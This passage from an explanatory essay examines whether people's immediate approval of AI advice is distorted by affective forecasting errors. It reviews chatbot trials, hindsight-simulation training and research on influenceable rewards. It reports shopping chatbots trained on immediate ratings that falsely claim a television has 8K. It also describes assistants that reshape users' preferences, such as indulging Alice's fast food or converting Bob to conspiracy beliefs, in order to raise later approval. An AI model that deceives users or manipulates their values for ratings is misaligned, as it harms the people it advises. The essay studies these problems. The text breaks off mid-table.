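The difference at seven days is fairly large (0.70 standard deviations) and very unlikely to be due to chance. At one month it is 0.26 standard deviations and still statistically significant (p = 0.017), though Menzel and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. The benefit shrank because the people without the chatbot caught up, while those who had used it did not relapse. The conversation seems to have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

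The result calls for caution, partly because about a third of participants did not answer at seven days. The control group had no conversation of any kind, so the benefit could have come from spending twenty minutes thinking about the breakup or from feeling helped. People in the chatbot group also saw their distress presented as a "breakup recovery score" before they began, which may have encouraged them to report progress.

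These results are compatible with those of Luettgau and colleagues. Menzel and colleagues chose people who had been through a breakup, gave them a chatbot designed for that problem, and asked about their distress over the breakup. Luettgau and colleagues asked mostly about life in general, which one conversation is less likely to change.

The breakup trial also involves affective forecasts. Menzel and colleagues give "this breakup proves I will not recover" as a typical belief, which is a prediction about future feelings and probably a wrong one. Students in Gilbert's research who imagined a breakup made a milder version of the same mistake. If the chatbot helped partly by correcting such predictions, an assistant that agreed with them might have earned more immediate approval and done less good. The trial can't confirm this because it collected ratings of the app right after the conversation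 and measured distress later, but recorded no predictions of how long the distress would last.

### When people expect too little

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured people's forecasts directly. AI companions are apps that converse like a friend or partner. In April 2023, the team randomly assigned people to spend fifteen minutes talking to a companion, talking to another person, talking to a chatbot that they believed was a person, using YouTube, or doing nothing. Participants reported how lonely they felt beforehand, predicted how lonely they would feel afterwards, and then reported how lonely they actually felt.

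The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, more than YouTube did, and more than participants had predicted. In another experiment, which lasted seven days, talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness throughout the week. De Freitas and colleagues call participants' underestimate an affective forecasting error, and compare it with research in which people avoided deep conversations with strangers because they expected to enjoy them less than they did.

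The team excluded about half of the 601 people it recruited for the fifteen-minute experiment, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they understood that they had first predicted their feelings and then reported them. The check guards against the kind of misreading that Levine and colleagues found in research on impact bias, but the large number who failed suggests that the questions were confusing. The results held when the team put these people back in.

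Participants may have misjudged what the chatbot could do rather than how they would feel about it. Many people in early 2023 had little idea how well a chatbot could hold a conversation, and a third of this sample had no experience with chatbots. Someone who expects clumsy replies will expect little comfort from them, and may be right about how clumsy replies would make her feel.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar underestimate with newer models. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated how supportive they expected an AI and a human stranger to be, and said which they would rather talk to. They then had a five-minute text conversation with one of the two, chosen at random. The 529 people who talked to GPT-4o or Claude rated its emotional support about a point higher than they had expected.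 This was a large change (0.91 standard deviations), and it appeared whether they had preferred the AI or the human.

People were less accurate about one another. Strangers were less judgemental than participants had expected, but those who had asked for a human and got one found the person less supportive than they had hoped (by 0.38 standard deviations). These are beliefs about a conversation partner's qualities, so they are only partly affective forecasts. The partners were also strangers recruited for the study, whereas the woman would presumably talk to a friend.

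In both sets of experiments, people undervalued the AI before they used it. This error can stop someone from opening the app, but it should distort her rating after the conversation less, because by then she has felt the relief. It could still distort ratings of advice. If the woman asks how to cope with lonely evenings in the new city and one answer suggests talking to a companion app, she may rate that answer lower because she wrongly doubts it would help. The forecasting error would then bias ratings against AI, whereas critics of immediate approval usually fear a bias in its favor.

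*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations), and the experiment didn't test whether the conversations would have been as hard as participants expected. If they overestimated the difficulty, the chatbot had caused a forecasting error that could keep them away from their friends.

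Preferences can also shift over longer periods. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily. Those whose conversations turned personal developed a stronger preference for talking to AI about personal matters and a weaker one for talking to humans. Like Kirk and colleagues' results, these show what participants wanted by the end, but not whether they would have been happier talking to people.

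### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked their access to more than thirty such services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the ban ended. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their emotional state and general well-being did not improve significantly.

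Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends and colleagues for help instead during the ban. Each of ChatGPT's answers might have deserved a thumbs-up, since the harm came from losing the conversations with people that the answers replaced. This doesn't contradict the companion experiments, because they compared fifteen minutes of AI conversation with fifteen minutes of other activities. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure forecasts, so their experiment can't show whether users expected AI to leave them lonelier or expected to feel worse without it.

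### Asking the same person three times

To show that forecasting errors distort approval, a study needs the same person to forecast how following an answer will feel, rate the answer immediately, and judge it later. The table shows how closely these trials met that requirement.

| | Forecast of feelings | Right after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Only whether they would miss the chatbot | Mood, ratings of the chatbot | Well-being after four weeks |
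| Luettgau and colleagues | None | Well-being, ratings of the advice | Well-being, and whether the advice had helped |
| Menzel and colleagues | None | Ratings of the app | Distress after a week and a month |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Expected loneliness | Loneliness | Loneliness over a week |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | None | Loneliness after two and four weeks |

De Freitas and colleagues did the closest work on forecasts, but they studied relief from a conversation, not the results of following advice. Luettgau and colleagues, whose study is the closest on advice, could have measured forecasts as well by asking one more question on the first day.

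Researchers could do this with decisions small enough to leave to chance, such as how to spend a free weekend or whether to join a choir. Each participant would ask an assistant for advice, see two answers and say which she preferred. For each answer, she would predict what would happen if she followed it and how she would feel about it four weeks later. The researchers would pick one answer at random and ask her to follow it, much as Levitt's participants let a coin decide. After four weeks, they would ask what had happened and how she felt, using the same wording as before, and have her rate the answer again.

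Asking separately about events and feelings would distinguish factual errors from affective ones. Asking about her mood on the first day would show whether she was simply cheerful when she rated the answers. The study would also need some participants who rate the answers twice without following either, to show how much ratings drift on their own, and some who make no predictions, in case predicting changes the ratings.

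The random draw matters because it shows how the rejected answers turn out. If people who had to follow their second choice ended up happier on average than people who got their first, that would be a reversal. Finding that people overrated the answer they preferred would not be enough, because random errors alone would produce that. Researchers would have to check whether the overrating was concentrated in particular kinds of answer, such as cautious or exciting ones. The later judgement would also have faults, since people adapt to whatever they end up with.

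Researchers would need about 780 people, half in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between people who followed their first choice and people who followed their second. If about a quarter of participants ignored the answer they drew, as in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the difference would shrink to about 0.15 standard deviations and the study would need about 1,400 people. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302.

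## Giving raters hindsight before they rate

A developer could simulate what would follow from each answer and show raters the result before they rate, rather than wait two years to ask the woman whether "go" was good advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a training method along these lines, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and tested it on chatbots that advise shoppers.

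### Adding an outcome to the rating

Normally a rater judges a conversation as soon as it ends. The new method adds a decision and an outcome before the rating:

1. A user asks the assistant for advice, such as which of three televisions has 8K resolution.
2. The user acts on the answer by buying one of the televisions or none.
3. A language model simulates what follows. It might report that the television has only 4K resolution.
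4. A rater judges the conversation with this outcome in view, and the developer trains the assistant on the ratings in the usual way.

Liang and colleagues call the model that simulates outcomes a world model, and they define two values that a rating might reflect. Let $s$ stand for the facts that decide how a choice turns out, such as the television's real resolution. Let $z$ stand for the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, which includes what she believes and determines what she will do. $EU(s,z)$ is how good the results will be for her, on average, if the facts are $s$ and she acts as someone in state $z$ would. The foresight value is

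$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[EU(s,z)],$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is her own belief about the facts and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything she thinks possible. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\,[EU(s,z)],$$

where $P^W$ is the world model's belief about the facts.

The assistant can change the user's state of mind by talking to her. In the foresight value, her state of mind affects both what she does and how well she expects it to turn out, so the assistant can raise the value by helping her choose well or by making her expect too much. In the hindsight value, her state of mind affects only what she does. The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so nothing the assistant says can bias its predictions.

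Suppose the woman needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one she is considering does not have it. Buying a suitable television is worth +1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant tells her that this one has 8K, she is 90% sure that it does and buys it.

| What the assistant tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
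| It has 8K | Buys it | +0.8 | −1 |
| It does not have 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on immediate approval would reward the lie by 0.8 points, while training on hindsight would reward the truth by 1 point. Hindsight training would still reward the truth if the world model were fairly inaccurate. For example, if the model gave the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the lie would have a hindsight value of −0.4.

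A world model's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says, and Liang and colleagues argue that they therefore do little harm. This is only partly true, because the assistant can still steer users towards choices that the world model overrates. If the world model always predicted that people who move to a new city have close friends within three months, training would favour advising people to move, whether or not the prediction was true.

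### Chatbots that sell televisions

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each customer had an absolute requirement and chose among three options that differed in price and eight other features. Only the chatbot could see all the features, so the customer had to ask about them.

The chatbots ran on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and what happened after each purchase, and also rated the chatbots. For each setting, the team collected 11,000 comparisons in which the larger model picked the better of two chatbots' service.

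They scored the results by what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. A customer who buys something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. If she needs an 8K television and the two that qualify are priced at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

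In the marketplace, the Llama-2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. But its customers' true utility averaged −0.71, so at least 71% of them must have bought something that failed their requirement. Hindsight training raised average true utility to +0.18, or +0.12 when Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much weaker one.

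In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K. The shop's list gave no resolution for the $1,010 set, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said it had 8K and recommended it. The hindsight-trained chatbot correctly recommended the $1,438 set. It also made fewer things up on general tests unrelated to shopping. Its average score on one set of these tests was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before either kind of training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

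All of this depends on a language model rating as people would. To check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's preference every time. This is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were about 75%.

### Two ratings in five minutes

They then ran a study in which 200 people each saw one of ten scenarios and talked to one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on simulated hindsight. Participants read a requirement such as "must have 8K resolution", asked the chatbot about the features or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

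| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants' immediate ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance. A few minutes later, they rated the conventionally trained one more than a point lower than before, while their rating of the other had not changed. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

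People who gave the honest, hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases, but immediate ratings of the other chatbot were unrelated to how good the purchase was.

The gap in hindsight ratings is far too large to be chance if each participant counts as separate evidence, but participants who saw the same scenario and chatbot probably read much the same text, because the replies were written in advance. The study is better described as a test of ten sets of replies from each chatbot. Both chatbots were also much weaker than current assistants, which may not lie so crudely about a television's resolution even if developers train them on immediate approval.

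### Right about the facts, wrong about the feelings

Participants changed their ratings because they learned that the chatbot had misled them, which corrected a factual forecast. Nobody owned the television or watched anything on it, and half of the participants finished the study in under five minutes, too little time to get used to anything. The researchers also assigned the requirement. A real buyer who insisted on 8K might get it and find that she can't see the difference from her sofa. In this study, she would have been told that her purchase met the requirement and would presumably have given a high hindsight rating.

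The definitions leave out affective forecasting errors in the same way. The user and the world model may differ on the facts, but both values use the same $EU$, so neither can be wrong about how good an outcome would feel. One could count the user's future feelings among the facts, but then the world model would have to predict them.

To separate the two kinds of error, let $s$ be what happens and $\hat{s}$ what the user expects to happen. Let $v(s)$ be how good it feels to live with $s$, and $\hat{v}(s)$ how good she predicts it would feel. Her error when she rates on the spot is

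$$\hat{v}(\hat{s}) - v(s) = \underbrace{\hat{v}(\hat{s}) - \hat{v}(s)}_{\text{wrong facts}} + \underbrace{\hat{v}(s) - v(s)}_{\text{wrong feelings}}.$$

Showing her what would happen replaces $\hat{s}$ with $s$ and removes the factual error. The affective error remains.

Simulated hindsight can make a rating worse. Suppose the woman expects to see her old friends every other weekend if she moves, and predicts a happiness of 7. A simulation then shows that she would see them only every other month, so she pictures the lonely weekends and predicts 4. If she would get used to it and end up at 6, her original rating was one point too high and her better-informed one is two points too low. The original was closer because her two errors, overestimating the visits and failing to foresee that she would adapt, partly cancelled out.

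A simulated outcome may also create new errors. People imagine events like "You lost the job after four months" too vividly, and a rater who reads that sentence just before judging the advice will think of little else.

Liang and colleagues prove that the further ahead a simulation looks, the closer a rater's choice between two answers comes to the choice she would make if she saw everything that followed. The proof assumes that, apart from random slips, she judges the outcomes she sees correctly, so it doesn't cover affective errors. It also shows how much a short simulation can miss. If each period counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, a simulation of $N$ periods can miss up to a fraction

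$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the largest possible difference between two choices. Suppose the woman gives each month 1% less weight than the month before. A simulation that stopped after three months could miss up to 96% of what matters to her, and one that stopped after two years up to 78%. These are worst cases, but the effects of a move last much longer than those of buying the wrong television.

Buyers in these experiments usually learned only about the item they had bought. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 one did too. The customer bought the $950 model, found that it met the requirement, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried showing raters the full set of facts, but nobody can do that for a life decision. Two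 years after moving, the woman will know how the new city turned out, but not what would have happened if she had stayed.

### Asking someone who has done it

To correct the affective error, a rater needs to know how an outcome feels to people who live with it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) tested the simple method of asking one of them. Psychologists call this surrogation, because the other person's experience stands in for one's own imagination.

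In their first experiment, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with one of eight men, then went on the date. Some made their prediction after seeing the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time magazine included his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that seeing the other woman's rating halved the prediction error. All the women saw both kinds of information before the date, so the groups differed only in which kind they had used to predict.

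The experiment was very small, with 33 women according to press reports and 25 according to the paper's abstract, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men supplied the rating and made no prediction. In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and were told that it showed they had an unflattering personality type. Those who had predicted their reaction from another student's reaction came 63% closer to their actual reaction than those who had predicted it from a description of the types.

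Most of the women did not believe that this would work. Three quarters thought they would have predicted better from the profile, and 84% said they would rather have a profile to predict how much they would enjoy a future date.

Another woman's rating could also have corrected errors of fact, because it reflects things a photograph doesn't reveal, such as whether a man is funny or talks only about himself. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* describes an earlier experiment in which missing facts were plainly the cause of people's errors. People who were told only what prize they would win mispredicted their feelings because they hadn't allowed for a tedious task that came with it. People who had only another participant's report predicted well, though they knew nothing about the prize. Surrogation, or relying on another person's report, improves forecasts, but that improvement doesn't show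 that people had mispredicted their feelings about facts they already knew.

Other people's experience is easiest to use as a guide where people react alike. Most people prefer warmth to cold and friends to enemies, but they differ more over whether they would like to live in a big city. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* recommends asking someone who has just got off a cruise ship what a cruise is like. Someone who took a cruise ten years ago would be less useful to ask, because people misremember how they felt.

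### What people do with a stranger's report

Outside a laboratory, people nearly always know something about the event as well. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, tested whether people with such knowledge still use other people's reports. In the first of five studies, 591 people, mostly students, imagined a doctor telling them they had kidney disease, and predicted how happy they would be after living with it for a year. Some read a description of dialysis, which takes about four hours a day, three days a week. Others learned only that ten people with the condition reported an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9. A third group got both.

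All three groups predicted that they would be less happy than they were at the time, which was 6.8 on average. Predictions were highest among those who had only the patients' rating, though still well below 6.5, and lowest among those who had only the description. Those who had both were in between. The patients' rating helped, but people trusted it less once they could picture the machine.

Walsh and Ayton then tested an invented illness. A description of it still weakened the influence of patients' ratings, so the effect doesn't depend on what people already believe about an illness. Telling people that the rating came from 1,000 patients instead of ten made no difference, so they weren't discounting the rating because the sample was small.

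In another study, Walsh and Ayton told people a made-up figure for patients' average happiness, 2.5, and it lowered their predictions. False reports therefore mislead people in much the same way that true ones help them. This matters if an assistant chooses which reports to show, because the woman could read three true, cheerful accounts from people who moved for work and be no better informed than before.

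Nobody in these studies became ill, so Walsh and Ayton could not compare people's predictions with how those people later felt, and they treated the patients' 6.5 as the right answer instead. The students were about 21 on average, and dialysis might be harder, or easier, for them than for the ten patients. The patients were also describing their happiness in general, and someone who is fairly happy overall may still hate every dialysis session.

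The psychologists who ran the speed-dating study later replicated their results with Korean participants, according to a grant report on Grantome, a database of publicly funded research. They also found that reports from strangers were as useful as reports from friends, although people expected friends' reports to be better. So the woman doesn't need to know anyone in the new city. She could ask people who moved there for work a year or two ago, and people who turned down a similar offer.

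A developer could do the same for paid raters. Next to the "go" and "stay" answers, it could show how satisfied a few hundred people were two years after each choice. The people who moved would differ from those who stayed, in ambition or closeness to family, for example, so the comparison would be fair only if something like Levitt's coin flip had decided who moved. But raters could compare even an imperfect average with what they imagine, and the assistant could not change that average by writing more persuasively.

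### Thinking about getting used to things

When no one has had the same experience, a person can still try to imagine it better. Psychologists have tried to help people do this, but some attempts have failed and others have worked only in limited circumstances, according to a grant summary on Grantome.

The most promising approach to long-lasting changes is the dialysis adaptation exercise mentioned earlier. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) compared such exercises with ones like the football fans' diary. According to Walsh and Ayton, only the adaptation exercises clearly helped. Ubel and colleagues concluded that people mispredict life with a health condition mainly because they don't foresee getting used to it.

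Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) reached a similar view using a different method in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. Because patients might overstate how well they feel on a questionnaire, the researchers collected reports from dialysis patients during their daily lives. They still concluded that healthy people fail to anticipate adaptation.

An exercise like this would be easy to add to a rating, since it would take a minute and need no simulation. Before the woman compares "go" and "stay", the screen could prompt her to remember a change she had dreaded and how she felt about it in the first week and six months later. Her forecast for the lonely weekends might then rise from 4 towards 6.

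The exercise pushes every forecast in the same direction, but people don't adapt to everything. Using two national surveys that followed the same people over years, the psychologist Richard Lucas reported in 2007 that long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in well-being. A rater who has just reminded herself that people get used to things may underrate advice that would prevent a lasting harm. She might also think less of the salary, since people get used to that as well, so whether the exercise changed her choice would depend on whether she had misjudged the harm or the salary more.

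### A conversation with yourself at fifty-five

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) let people talk to an AI version of themselves thirty years older. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each of whom named an unsettled choice between two options. Most of the choices were about education, careers or moving. A language model wrote the memories of an older self who had chosen one of the options, and software aged the participant's photograph and copied their voice. Participants then talked to this older self for seven to ten minutes.

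Some participants met the self who had chosen option A, some met the self who had chosen option B, and some met both. A fourth group met both, plus a third self who had taken an option C that the model had invented. Someone torn between medicine and engineering, for example, might meet a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought the decision over as they usually would and pressed a button when they had finished.

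| Older selves | Change counted | With older selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. The percentages imply that seven of 38 people switched to A after meeting that self, compared with three of 37 in the control group. A few people choosing differently could change such a result, and the simplest test of those numbers gives weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.068.

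Poonsiriwong and colleagues instructed the model to show how each choice could turn out well, and they say that the older selves are simulations, not predictions. In one of their examples, an older self talks about published papers, tenure and financial security. The woman's older selves would both have been content, whether she had moved to the new city or stayed. Hearing from both might help her notice what she cares about, but she can't learn from them which life would feel better. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and it will be thirty years before anyone can check how their choices turned out.

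A simulated older self also lacks the safeguard that makes hindsight simulation work. Liang and colleagues keep the simulated outcome separate from the assistant's answer, so the assistant gains nothing by being optimistic. If the same assistant gave the advice and then played the contented 55-year-old woman who had followed it, a charming performance would raise its rating. Making the older self more vivid and engaging could therefore make the forecast less accurate.

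### Does a simulated person make human mistakes?

For advice like "go" or "stay", a world model would have to simulate feelings as well as facts. It would need to predict whether the woman will mind the train less by March. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a simulated feeling with how someone later felt, so their results don't show whether a language model would predict her feelings better than she would.

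There are reasons to expect either result. Language models learn from what people write, which includes a great deal about what they dread and hope for, so a model that imitates people well will imitate their forecasts too. In Liang and colleagues' check, the large Llama model made the same choices as shoppers 95% of the time. That is useful for simulating shoppers, but if shoppers tend to overrate sharp screens, an accurate imitation will too. But people also write about how things turned out, including on forums for dialysis patients and for people who have moved abroad. A model has been trained on far more of these accounts than the woman could read, and it might give them more weight than Walsh and Ayton's students gave to patients' ratings.

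The wording of the request probably matters. A developer who tells a model to play a woman about to move, and asks how she will feel in two years, may get a typical human forecast. If the model instead plays a woman who moved two years ago and is asked how her week has been, its answer may be closer to a report. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

A test would need events for which researchers have both people's forecasts and other people's later reports. Let $H$ be the average human forecast, $E$ the average experience and $M$ the model's prediction. The share of the human error that the model repeats is

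$$\frac{M - E}{H - E}.$$

A model scores 1 if its predictions match people's predictions and 0 if they match people's actual experience. In the dialysis example, healthy people gave a rating of 0.39 and patients gave 0.56, so a model that answered 0.45 would have repeated about 65% of the error.

The dialysis figures would make a poor test, however, because they are published and a model may have read them. It could recall 0.56 from memory and still be wrong about the woman's move. Researchers would need results published after the model was trained. They would also need to test pairs of options, not only single events, because a simulator that exaggerates everything equally still ranks the options the same way.

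A simulator's errors matter more than one rater's, because individual raters' mistakes mostly average out, while a model that simulates every outcome makes the same mistakes throughout. If it exaggerates how long people grieve over a lost job, every comparison about a risky career move will lean towards staying, and collecting more comparisons won't correct this.

Developers could reduce the risk by checking the simulator's predictions against follow-ups with real users. Some months after a conversation about a job or a move, they could ask a sample of users what they did and how they feel now. A few thousand replies would be too few to train an assistant on directly, but they might be enough to show that the simulator consistently underestimates how happy people are after moving.

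## Why later satisfaction is an imperfect standard

Replies from real users can correct a simulator only if the replies are themselves reliable. The fourth step of the argument for hindsight ratings is that later judgements contain less error. This is true for matters of fact, because after two years the woman knows what the flat costs and whether the firm survived. Her feelings about the move are harder to interpret, because they depend partly on how well she copes, and she might have coped just as well if she had been given the opposite advice.

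### Coming to like what happened

Suppose she moves, has a miserable first winter, and by the end of the second year her happiness is back to 6 out of 10. She has decided that she was stagnating in the old job and that her friends were drifting apart anyway. This kind of reinterpretation, which participants in the immune neglect experiments failed to foresee, leads her to rate the "go" answer highly. If she had stayed, she might also be at 6, proud of having put her friends first, and rate the "stay" answer just as highly.

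A user might move to a new city on an assistant's advice and later rate that advice highly. If feelings are what matter, her rating is correct, because she is content. If she would be equally content in either city, the choice mattered less than she thought. But her rating may show only that she adjusts well. If she would have approved of either answer, a developer learns very little from her rating about which one was better.

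Being content and approving of a past choice are different things. If someone moves and is content afterward, her contentment should count for as long as it lasts. But her saying "I'm glad I moved" doesn't show that her life is better than it would have been if she had stayed. Approval of a choice can even rise when happiness doesn't, as it did among those of Levitt's participants who made a minor change because of a coin toss.

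A single late rating also misses the time she took to recover. Suppose moving at first makes her 2 points less happy than staying would have, and this gap shrinks by about 5.6% a month, to 0.5 points after two years. The average gap over the two years is

$$\frac{2 - 0.5}{\ln 4} \approx 1.1 \text{ points},$$

so a developer who asked only at the end would see less than half of what the advice had cost her. Short questions every few weeks would come closer to measuring her experienced utility.

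Coping could also bias hindsight ratings towards advice that people can't undo. If people who resigned outright end up more satisfied with their choice than people who took a year's unpaid leave, as Gilbert and Ebert's results suggest, training on their ratings would favour telling users to resign. Users whose new firm went bankrupt would lower the hindsight ratings for resigning, provided enough of them replied. Immediate ratings probably favour advice that people can undo.

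### Smaller gaps need more ratings

Adaptation also makes it harder to tell which of two answers is better. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to follow "go" or "stay" and later compares the average ratings of the two groups. Let $\delta$ be the true gap between the averages and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of individual ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

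$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of 2 points requires about 16 people in each group, and a gap of 0.5 requires about 251. The gap is a quarter of the size, so the developer needs sixteen times as many ratings.

This assumes that the spread of ratings stays the same. If individual differences also shrank to a quarter, 16 people would still be enough. That seems unlikely over two years, because events unrelated to the advice, such as new managers, illnesses and love affairs, will push people's ratings apart.

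A reward model trained on these ratings would learn a weaker preference too. If the ratings are normally distributed and the gap is 2 points, a random person who followed the better answer gives a higher rating than a random person who followed the worse one 76% of the time. When the gap is 0.5, that falls to 57%, and the best-fitting difference in scores falls from 1.15 to 0.28. People don't adapt to a broken spreadsheet formula in the same way, so training on hindsight ratings would give advice about people's lives less weight relative to practical help, while training on immediate ratings gives it too much because those ratings include exaggerated forecasts.

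The developer could ask sooner. After three months, the gap would still be about 1.7 points, and the study would need only 1.4 times as many people as one run on the first day. But the woman would not yet be used to the salary, so her answer would still contain some of the error that hindsight is meant to remove.

### Credit and blame in the wrong place

Projection bias makes people judge the future by their present state. People looking back can make a similar mistake, crediting or blaming an option for feelings that came from the state they were in when they experienced it. Economists call this attribution bias.

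*Attribution Bias in Major Decisions* (Haggag, Patterson and colleagues, 2019; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2021) studied students at the United States Military Academy. The academy assigns timetables almost at random, so students who take a course early in the morning should otherwise resemble those who take it later. Students whose general education course met at 7:30 a.m. were roughly 10% less likely to major in that subject. If 100 in every 1,000 students with a later class chose it, about 90 in every 1,000 with the early class would. Having other classes immediately before the course had a similar effect.

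The students apparently blamed the subject for the effects of their tiredness. Tired students may also have learned less, which would be a better reason to choose another major, but Haggag and colleagues conclude that competing explanations are difficult to reconcile with the pattern of results. The students chose their majors after taking the course, so the error persisted over time, unlike the woman's anger at her manager, which would mostly fade after a night's sleep.

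*Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* (Haggag, Pope and colleagues, 2019) reports the same error in an experiment that varied how thirsty people were when they tried a new drink, and in data on how the weather during an amusement park visit affected whether visitors returned. A university index in Shanghai lists the article as retracted without giving a reason. The label may belong to a duplicate record, but the study of students is safer evidence.

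Attribution bias can take almost the same mathematical form as projection bias. Let $u(c,s)$ be how good life in the new city is for the woman in her ordinary state, and $u(c,s')$ how good it was in the state she was in while she lived through it. Her remembered value is then

$$(1-\gamma)\,u(c,s) + \gamma\,u(c,s'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the bias. Suppose her father dies soon after she moves. The city would ordinarily be worth 6 to her, but it was worth 2 while she was grieving. With $\gamma$ at 0.3, she looks back on it as worth 4.8. If staying would ordinarily have been worth 5.5, she concludes that "go" was bad advice, although she would have grieved in either city.

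Across many users, such errors cancel out only if misfortune is as common among those who moved as among those who stayed, and it may not be. For example, people often move after a divorce and might blame the new city for sadness the divorce caused.

Disappointment can mislead people similarly. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) model people who mistake the effects of their own expectations for qualities of the thing they are judging. If these people also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they become too pessimistic about options whose outcomes vary a lot.

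Suppose life in the new city alternates between months worth 8 and months worth 4, while staying is always worth 6. The woman expects 6 every month, so a good month brings an extra point of delight and a bad month takes away 2 points for disappointment. If she attributes these reactions to the city, she values it at 5.5 and rates moving below staying, although the months in the city were worth 6 on average without them.

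She has also lived only one of the two options, so to say that "go" was better than "stay", she must imagine the two years she would have spent in the old city. This is an affective forecast about the past. If she has just heard that her old firm is cutting jobs, she may picture those years as a long wait for dismissal and overlook the evenings with her friends. The focusing illusion can then distort her verdict again, even if she reports her own happiness accurately.

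Later ratings also have three more familiar problems. Outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out, could make her blame sensible advice for a bankruptcy nobody could have foreseen. Her memory of the two years may depend too much on their worst and most recent moments, as the cold-water volunteers' memories did. Users who never answer a follow-up may have fared better or worse than those who do.

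### Shaping the person who will judge

So far, the woman's own mind and circumstances have distorted her later judgement. Training an assistant on that judgement adds another problem, because the assistant can get a high rating by changing what she will approve of instead of by giving good advice.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries works better than urging her to eat well. It therefore supports her fast-food habit, and she ends up satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

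To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions one after another and earns a reward for each. Normally one fixed rule sets the rewards. In their version, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. If $R_\theta(a)$ is the value that a person in state $\theta$ puts on action $a$, then judging a series of $H$ actions in hindsight means adding up

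$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t),$$

where $\theta_H$ is her state of mind at the end. The person the system has produced judges everything it did.

In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. He now values each showing at −100, but as a believer he would value each at +100. Three showings therefore total −300 by his current values and +300 by his later ones, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

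| Whose values count | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
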